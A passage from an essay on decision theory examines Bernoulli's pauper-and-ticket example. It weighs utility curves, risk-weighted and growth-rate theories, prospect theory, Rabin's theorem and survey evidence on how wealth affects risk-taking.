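Even the contrast between the pauper and the rich man has limits, because the rich man may mind risk less. With a weight of 0.48 on winning, he would value the ticket at 9,600. To rule this out, we would have to follow one man who comes into a fortune and then wants more for his ticket. Buchak's r depends only on probabilities, so it can't raise his price, and the change must come from his utility curve. Not every concave curve would produce that change, as the exponential curve showed.

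The example of the rich man also limits how much pure dislike of risk one can add to Bernoulli's theory. If r(½) is 0.4, no concave utility curve can make the ticket worth more than 8,000 ducats to anybody. With logarithmic utility, the beggar would sell it for 734 ducats and the man with 100,000 ducats would sell it for 7,565. Anyone who agrees with Bernoulli that this man should pay 9,000, and who thinks that money has diminishing value, must set his r(½) above 0.45.

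Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that dislike of risk is different from the value of money. Buchak treats it as neither a belief nor a desire, but they think it is a desire, because a man who would rather have five dollars than a bet worth five on average surely wants the world to be one way rather than another and will act to make it so. In their theory, people have desires about chances themselves, so an even chance of a prize may be worth more or less than half the prize. The miser values raising his chance from zero to one half at 8,000 ducats, and from one half to certainty at 12,000.

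Stefánsson and Bradley connect this with a puzzle about unknown chances. Suppose one ticket depends on a fair coin, and another depends on a coin that has either two heads or two tails, but the holder doesn't know which. He is equally confident of winning with either ticket, and the formula above gives both the same value. Yet many people prefer to bet when they know the chances. On Stefánsson and Bradley's theory, the fair coin gives him half a chance for sure, while the other gives him a whole chance or none, so he prefers the fair coin if half a chance is worth more to him than half of a whole one. But then a miser would want more than 10,000 ducats for Bernoulli's ticket. If a pauper prefers the fair coin and also sells for 9,000, Stefánsson and Bradley still have to explain the sale by the diminishing value of money.

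### What the miser's consistency costs

Defenders of expected utility reply that the miser violates the independence axiom and will make plans he later abandons. Suppose he gives a probability p the weight r(p) = 0.6p + 0.4p², which is 0.4 at one half. A preliminary draw gives him a 10% chance of receiving the ticket, which he could then sell for 9,000 ducats. Before the draw, planning to sell gives him a 10% chance of 9,000, which he values at 0.064 × 9,000 = 576. Planning to keep the ticket gives him a 5% chance of 20,000, which he values at 0.031 × 20,000 = 620, so he plans to keep it. But if he receives the ticket, he values it at 0.4 × 20,000 = 8,000 and sells. Before the draw, he would pay up to 44 ducats to have someone stop him from selling.

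Independence rules this out, because the preliminary draw is the same under both plans. The miser can answer that his situation has changed. Before the draw he will probably end up with nothing, whichever plan he chooses, and afterwards he would be giving up a certain 9,000. The economist Maurice Allais described a similar pattern in 1953, and many people who show it don't seem irrational. A miser who foresees that he will sell can also value the opportunity at 576 from the start, so the sale doesn't surprise him. But he can't carry out the plan he likes best without some means of binding himself to it. Although this is a disadvantage, I doubt that it is a contradiction, since whether it is one depends on whether the possible outcomes of a gamble should be judged one at a time.

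Another response keeps the axiom but describes the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down 9,000 ducats is worse than just winning nothing, because of the regret. If a man values every ducat equally but would give 2,000 ducats to avoid that regret, the ticket is worth ½ × 20,000 − ½ × 2,000 = 9,000 ducats to him. So the sale doesn't establish diminishing marginal utility of money, even for someone who accepts all four axioms. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the axioms become trivial if we can redescribe outcomes however we like. The dispute remains open. In *Rational risk‐aversion*, Bottomley and Williamson (2023) consider expected utility theory too restrictive and also find fault with Buchak's theory.

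### Growth in place of utility

Ole Peters rejects the choice between the value of money and the dislike of risk as explanations for refusing a gamble. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2010) derives Bernoulli's logarithm from how a person's wealth grows over time, without using utility. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2026) gives the example of a coin that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a gambler who keeps playing almost certainly loses about 5% a round in the long run. When gains and losses multiply wealth, the logarithms of the multipliers add up, so the expected change in the logarithm of wealth is the long-run growth rate.

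For the beggar, the ticket multiplies wealth by 201 or by 1. Over many such rounds, his wealth would grow by a factor of about 14.2 per round. Taking a sure 1,318 ducats multiplies his wealth by the same factor, so this method gives the same price as Bernoulli's. But the repeated rounds are strange, because if the beggar wins the first, he has 20,100 ducats, and the next ticket must pay about four million to multiply his wealth by 201 again.

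If someone gets the same 20,000-ducat ticket every time, the winnings add to his wealth instead of multiplying it. Peters and Adamou show that linear utility then maximises growth, so the ticket is worth its expected value of 10,000 ducats. They suggest that additive changes may suit someone who lives on wages without savings, and multiplicative ones someone with a lot of invested capital. This would reverse the contrast between Bernoulli's two men. The pauper should refuse 9,000 ducats for the ticket, and the rich man would value it at only 9,545.

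Bernoulli's pauper, however, has one ticket and one draw. Peters doubts that any decision is truly isolated: "Does the individual making the decision die immediately after the event?" Of course the pauper's life goes on, but this doesn't give the growth rate anything to say about the sale. Suppose that he has wealth w beforehand and x after the sale or the draw, and that x then grows by a factor G every year. After T years he has xGᵀ, and the average logarithmic growth rate of his wealth, measured from w, is

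log G + log(x/w)/T.

The last term vanishes as T increases, so his long-run growth rate is the same whether he sells the ticket, keeps it and wins, or keeps it and loses, although he is much richer in one case than in another. Waiting doesn't settle which choice was better either, since keeping the ticket still has an even chance of having left him ahead.

The economist Paul Samuelson raised a related objection to earlier arguments for maximising growth. He argued in 1971 that a policy may be almost certain to come out ahead eventually and still be wrong for someone who faces a limited number of rounds and cares enough about the unlikely outcomes. Peters and Adamou answer such critics partly by citing experiments in which people's apparent utility curves changed when the experimenters changed how wealth grew. If those results hold, people's choices about gambles depend more on circumstances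 than Bernoulli allowed, but the pauper still needs some way to compare 9,000 ducats now with an even chance of 20,000.

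## Do poor and rich people value such tickets as Bernoulli said?

Researchers have asked real people versions of both of Bernoulli's questions, the pauper's about selling a ticket and the rich man's about buying one.

In a 1995 survey, the Bank of Italy asked 8,135 heads of household a question similar to the rich man's. They had to name the most they would pay for a hypothetical security that was equally likely to bring them a gain of 10 million lire (€5,165) or to lose them whatever they had paid for it. Guiso and Paiella (2008), in *Risk Aversion, Wealth, and Background Risk*, used the answers to estimate each person's absolute risk aversion.

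Someone who cared only about expected value would pay up to 10 million lire, because at that price the possible loss equals the possible gain. Of the 3,297 people who gave a usable answer, 96% would pay less, so they were risk-averse. The median price was €516 and the mean was €1,161.

People with more money offered more, as Bernoulli would expect, but the correlation between the price and a household's cash on hand was only 0.18. Differences in cash on hand account for about 3% of the variation in prices, and Guiso and Paiella report "massive unexplained heterogeneity". They also estimate how risk tolerance, the inverse of absolute risk aversion, changes with resources. The elasticity is between 0.6 and 0.75, so a household with twice the resources of another has a risk tolerance about 50% to 70% higher. It would be 100% higher with logarithmic utility, and no higher with the exponential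 curve, under which both of Bernoulli's men put the same price on the ticket. The survey rules out the exponential curve and supports Bernoulli on the direction of the difference between rich and poor, but the difference is smaller than his logarithm implies.

The logarithm does much worse on the prices themselves. In §14 Bernoulli works out how much a person with wealth w should stake on an even bet to win g:

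stake = wg/(w + g).

At this stake, losing would reduce logarithmic utility by as much as winning would increase it. Bernoulli's formula gives a stake of about €4,450 for someone with €32,100, the median cash on hand in the survey. The median answer in the survey was €516, less than an eighth of that. For the formula to give €516, a person's total wealth would have to be only about €570. Counting earning power as wealth, as Bernoulli does, widens the discrepancy, because more wealth brings the formula's result closer to €5,165.

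The €516 median is only a rough estimate. Nobody had to pay anything, and the median is exactly one million lire, a tenth of the prize, so many people may have just named a round number. About six in ten of those asked gave no usable answer. If some of them didn't want such a security at any price, the most cautious people are missing and the true median is lower.

Guiso and Paiella also found that people were more risk-averse when they were more likely to face an uncertain income or have trouble borrowing. A poor man may therefore put a low price on the ticket partly because his income is unsteady and he has trouble borrowing.

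*The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) analyses a survey in which 232 French and 240 British adults faced almost the same question as the pauper. They chose between an even chance of €800 and a sure sum, which rose in steps from €100 to €700. Someone who went by expected value would prefer the gamble in three of the seven choices and be indifferent in a fourth. The participants preferred it in 2.31 on average, which corresponds to a selling price of roughly €280. Bernoulli's formula gives €376 even for a person whose entire wealth is €3,000, the median monthly household income in the sample. These choices were also hypothetical, but people were again more cautious than the logarithm implies.

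### People who become richer

Rich and poor people may differ in temperament as well as in money, so a better test is to follow the same people after they become richer. *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences* does this using three Swedish lotteries that assigned prizes at random. A $100,000 windfall reduced the share of risky assets in a household's portfolio by 5 percentage points.

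This can be consistent with Bernoulli's theory, which concerns how much money a person will put at risk, because a smaller fraction of a larger portfolio can be more money. Suppose a woman with logarithmic utility has savings of $100,000 and earning power worth $400,000. If she wants a tenth of her total wealth in shares, she buys $50,000 of them, which is half her savings. After winning $100,000, she wants $60,000 in shares, which is only 30% of her $200,000 savings. The study also finds that its results are consistent with constant relative risk aversion, the family of utility curves that includes the logarithm, once a model includes earning power that people can't sell.

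By contrast, comparisons between Swedish households suggest that richer ones hold a larger share of their financial wealth in risky assets. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026), which describes the evidence as mixed, cites a 2014 estimate by Calvet and Sodini that this share has an elasticity of about 0.2 with respect to financial wealth. If one household has 10% more financial wealth than another, its risky share is about 2% higher (40.8% instead of 40%, say), and it holds about 12% more money in risky assets. Risky holdings therefore rise slightly more than in proportion to wealth, whereas the Italian risk tolerance rose less than in proportion.

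Bacon, Conte and Moffatt (2019), in *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population*, followed Germans over time and used the stock market index as a stand-in for wealth. They measured attitudes to risk with a general question about willingness to take risks and a hypothetical investment in a lottery. Only one of these measures gave strong evidence that absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises. A share index is a poor guide to the wealth of people who own no shares, so I give this result less weight than the Swedish ones.

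### "Bernoulli's error"

All these studies look for a link between wealth and risk, but the psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that people mostly don't consider their wealth when they choose. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), he calls the assumption that people value final states of wealth "Bernoulli's error" and argues against it with a pair of problems.

The first problem offers an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Few people want this gamble, and being $100 poorer wouldn't change their minds. The second offers a choice between losing $100 for certain and an even chance of winning $50 or losing $200. Most people prefer the gamble, and being $100 richer wouldn't change their minds. Suppose someone has $9,900 when she faces the first problem and $10,000 when she faces the second. Both times she is choosing between a certain $9,900 and an even chance of $10,050 or $9,800.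 If she cared only about her final wealth, she would make the same choice in both problems.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe such choices. In this theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, which is usually what they have now. The value curve is concave for gains, which makes people avoid risk, and convex for losses, which makes them seek it. It is also 2 to 2.5 times as steep for losses as for gains, which Kahneman calls loss aversion.

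In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a gain of x has a value of x to the power 0.88, and that people give an even chance of a gain a weight of about 0.42. The selling price S of Bernoulli's ticket then solves

S^0.88 = 0.42 × 20,000^0.88,

which gives about 7,500 ducats. Wealth doesn't appear in the equation, so the pauper would sell for 9,000, and so would a rich man who held the ticket. A buyer at 9,000 would gain 11,000 ducats or lose 9,000, and since the loss counts more than twice as heavily, he would refuse. On the 1992 estimates nobody, however rich, would pay more than about 5,350.

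So prospect theory agrees with Bernoulli about what the pauper may do and predicts that the rich man will do what Bernoulli thought foolish. These positions are compatible because Bernoulli was giving advice, not predicting behavior. But the theory doesn't fit the Italian survey well. If losses count 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains, the theory predicts that people will pay roughly €2,100 to €2,600 for the security, four or five times the median answer, and that the price won't rise with their resources.

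The prediction for the pauper also depends on his reference point. The figure of 7,500 applies if he sees both the sale and the prize as gains. If he already thinks of the buyer's money as his own, keeping the ticket means risking a loss, and he would sell for as little as 5,350. If he has grown attached to the ticket, he may want more. Kahneman reports that people often ask at least twice as much for a consumer good they own as they would pay to get it. In the same experiments, people showed no such reluctance to trade tokens that stood for money, and a lottery ticket seems closer to a token than to a consumer good.

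One reply to Kahneman is that Bernoulli does start from present wealth, drawing his curve from that point and measuring gains to one side and losses to the other. Van Erp, Linger and van Gelder (2014), in *Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory*, read the formula as measuring how large a change seems relative to what a person has, and argue that it already captures loss aversion. Their example is a student with $300 a month who may gain or lose $200. Under the logarithmic formula, the loss counts 2.15 times as much as the gain, close to Kahneman's figure. For a rich man with a million dollars who may gain or lose $100,000, the ratio is only 1.1.

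This doesn't answer Kahneman's problems. If the student gains or loses only $10, the loss counts just 3% more than the gain, so the logarithm can't explain why people with far more money than the student turn down an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Where the curve starts doesn't matter either, because moving the zero of a utility scale changes no choice. Under logarithmic utility, anyone with more than $400 should take the gamble in both problems, but most people take it only in the second.

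A better reply separates advice from description, and Kahneman partly accepts it. He grants that reasonable people are supposed to take the long view, and that if they do, final wealth is the right thing to consider. But he objects that "the long term is not where life is lived" and that a theory that leaves out the pain of loss gives advice that makes people worse off as they experience their lives. I think Bernoulli has the stronger case when the ticket is one of a merchant's hundreds of ventures. Kahneman reports that experienced traders of sports cards were much less reluctant to part with what they owned.

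Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, object to Kahneman's picture of economists. They argue that many economists use utility maximisation as a flexible way to represent whatever might enter a reasonable person's decision, without believing that people obey the axioms of rational choice. Such an economist can drop the assumption that utility depends on final wealth and keep the rest of the method.

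### Refusing a small bet

Matthew Rabin's theorem of 2000 strengthens the case against explaining ordinary caution by diminishing marginal utility. Suppose someone refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110. With logarithmic utility this makes sense only if

(w − 100)(w + 110) < w²,

that is, if the person's wealth is below $1,100. The formula in §14 gives the same limit, since with $1,100 the largest sensible stake for a gain of $110 is exactly $100. Plenty of people with much more than $1,100 would refuse this bet. Bernoulli doesn't expect them to, because he remarks in §9 that the old rule of expected value remains approximately valid in games of insignificant moment.

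Rabin showed that trying to save diminishing marginal utility with a curve that bends more sharply than the logarithm has absurd results. His argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose that a person's utility of wealth is concave and that she would refuse the bet however rich she was.

1. Because she would refuse after gaining $110, the next $110 can add no more utility than the last $100 she gained.
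2. By concavity, that last $100 added at most 10/11 of the utility of the first $110.
3. The same holds at every later step, so each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before.
4. These amounts form a geometric series, so all possible gains together are worth less than 11 times the first $110.
5. Losing $100 costs at least as much utility as gaining $110 adds, since otherwise she would accept the bet.
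6. By concavity again, losing $1,100 costs at least 11 times as much as losing $100.

She would therefore not risk $1,100 on an even chance of winning any sum, even a billion dollars. Rabin's own calculation puts the loss at $1,000. Hardly anyone is like this, so people must refuse small bets for some other reason, and loss aversion is an obvious candidate.

The theorem doesn't apply to Bernoulli's beggar, because the prize is 200 times his wealth and concavity can easily explain caution about stakes of that size. But it casts doubt on any attempt to infer the utility curve from people's answers about modest sums, and €800 is a modest sum for most of the households in the French and British survey.

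### The prisoner and the lottery player

Bernoulli's theory has the opposite difficulty in explaining why poor people buy lottery tickets. He holds in §13 that even a fair game is a bad bargain for both players. If each has 100 ducats and stakes 50 on an even chance, each loses the equivalent of 13 ducats by playing. State lotteries in the United States are much worse than fair, returning about 70 cents on the dollar. Yet the average adult in the poorest 1% of zip codes spends $600 a year on tickets, against $150 in the richest 1%, according to figures that Du Buisson de Courson quotes.

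In 1948, Milton Friedman and L. J. Savage, the statistician who later recommended translating Bernoulli's paper, tried to explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. Their utility curve is concave at low wealth, then convex for a stretch, then concave again. A person just below the convex stretch will insure against losses and still pay more than the expected value for a small chance of a much better life. Harry Markowitz replied in 1952 that the curve had implausible implications for people at other levels of wealth. He proposed that its bends depend on changes from a person's customary wealth, an idea that anticipates Kahneman's work.

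Bernoulli already gave an example of a convex stretch: the rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom. If freedom is all the prisoner cares about, he would turn down a sure 1,900 ducats for the lottery ticket, because 1,900 leaves him in his cell and the ticket gives him an even chance of getting out. The beggar with logarithmic utility would sell for 1,318. The prisoner would sell for 2,000, and certainly for 9,000, because either sum is enough to set him free.

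Bernoulli dismissed such cases as "exceedingly rare exceptions". De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) think in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking* that they are common among the poor, because people can't satisfy a basic need bit by bit. A tenant who pays 90% of the rent may still be evicted. Utility therefore rises slowly while the need is out of reach, steeply around the point where people can meet it, and slowly again above that point. People just above this threshold should be especially careful, and people below it should take risks they would otherwise avoid.

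The survey with the €800 gamble tested this prediction. Du Buisson de Courson found a V when he plotted willingness to gamble against how secure people felt. Willingness fell as people felt less secure, then rose again among those who felt most at risk of losing their home, their job or everything. He found no V when he used income relative to unavoidable costs. That is a serious gap in the evidence, though people may know things about their situation that their income doesn't show. Risk-taking also varied more among people with fewer resources, as one would expect if some were just above the threshold and others just below.

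Earlier studies are similarly divided. In rich countries, most found that people with less money take fewer risks in experimental gambles. In poor countries, some found the same, others found no relation, and a few, including one of Indian farmers, found that the poorest took the most risks. Among Americans over 50, the poorest and richest fifths were the most willing to take risks, and those who depended heavily on social security took more risks the day before their payment arrived. In *Living on the Edge* (2026), Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 very poor people in France. Most of those just above the threshold put safety first. Cheating and stealing were rare and occurred only in cases of severe hardship without any outside help.

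None of this gives the pauper a reason to refuse 9,000 ducats for his ticket, since that sum would lift him far above any such threshold. The threshold matters when the offer is small. Bernoulli's logarithm implies that the poorer a man is, the less he will accept for the ticket, but this may be false for a man whose needs begin at 2,000 ducats.

### Does the same gain do a pauper more good?

Most of the modern evidence on Bernoulli's premise that a gain matters more to a pauper comes from asking people how happy or satisfied they are. In a 2008 paper, Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used surveys from more than 50 countries to estimate how fast the benefit of extra income declines as income rises. They put the elasticity at about 1.26, which means that an extra euro does someone about 2.4 times as much good as it does a person with twice the income. This is close to the factor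 of 2 implied by Bernoulli's logarithm.

Richer people might report more happiness for reasons other than money, such as better health. Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn avoided part of this problem in a 2022 experiment. Two wealthy donors gave each of 200 people in seven countries $10,000, while a control group got nothing. The money made people happier, and the gain was about three times as large in the lower-income countries as in the higher-income ones. Other differences between the countries may explain some of that gap, but the finding that the money made people happier doesn't depend on comparing rich people with poor ones.

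This is good evidence for Bernoulli's premise, but it doesn't establish what either man should do with the ticket, partly because it is unclear which kind of happiness should count. Kahneman imagines two investors, one who has gone from 4 million to 3 million and another who has gone from 1 million to 1.1 million. The first has more reason to be satisfied with her finances, but the second is probably happier today. A survey taken soon after a windfall may measure the pleasure of the change along with the benefit of being richer.

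Another problem is that the steps on a happiness scale may not matter equally to the person giving the ratings. Suppose the pauper would rate his life at 2 out of 10 if he ended up with nothing, 6 if he sold the ticket for 9,000 ducats, and 7 if he won 20,000. Keeping the ticket would give him an average rating of 4.5, so he should sell if the steps are equal. But if the step from 6 to 7 meant more to him than the four steps from 2 to 6 together, he could give the same ratings and sensibly keep the ticket. Even if the steps were equal, he might dislike risk to his happiness itself, as the previous section explained.

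*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) approaches this problem by asking people to gamble with life satisfaction itself. In an imagined medical decision, they choose between a guaranteed level of satisfaction and a treatment that may leave them better off, worse off or, in some versions, dead. In another task, they choose as policymakers between giving everyone the same level of satisfaction and giving some people more than others. The method shows how much weight a person puts on each step of the satisfaction scale. But these weights come from choices among gambles, so the resulting curve can't serve as independent evidence that the pauper sells his ticket because further money would do him less good.
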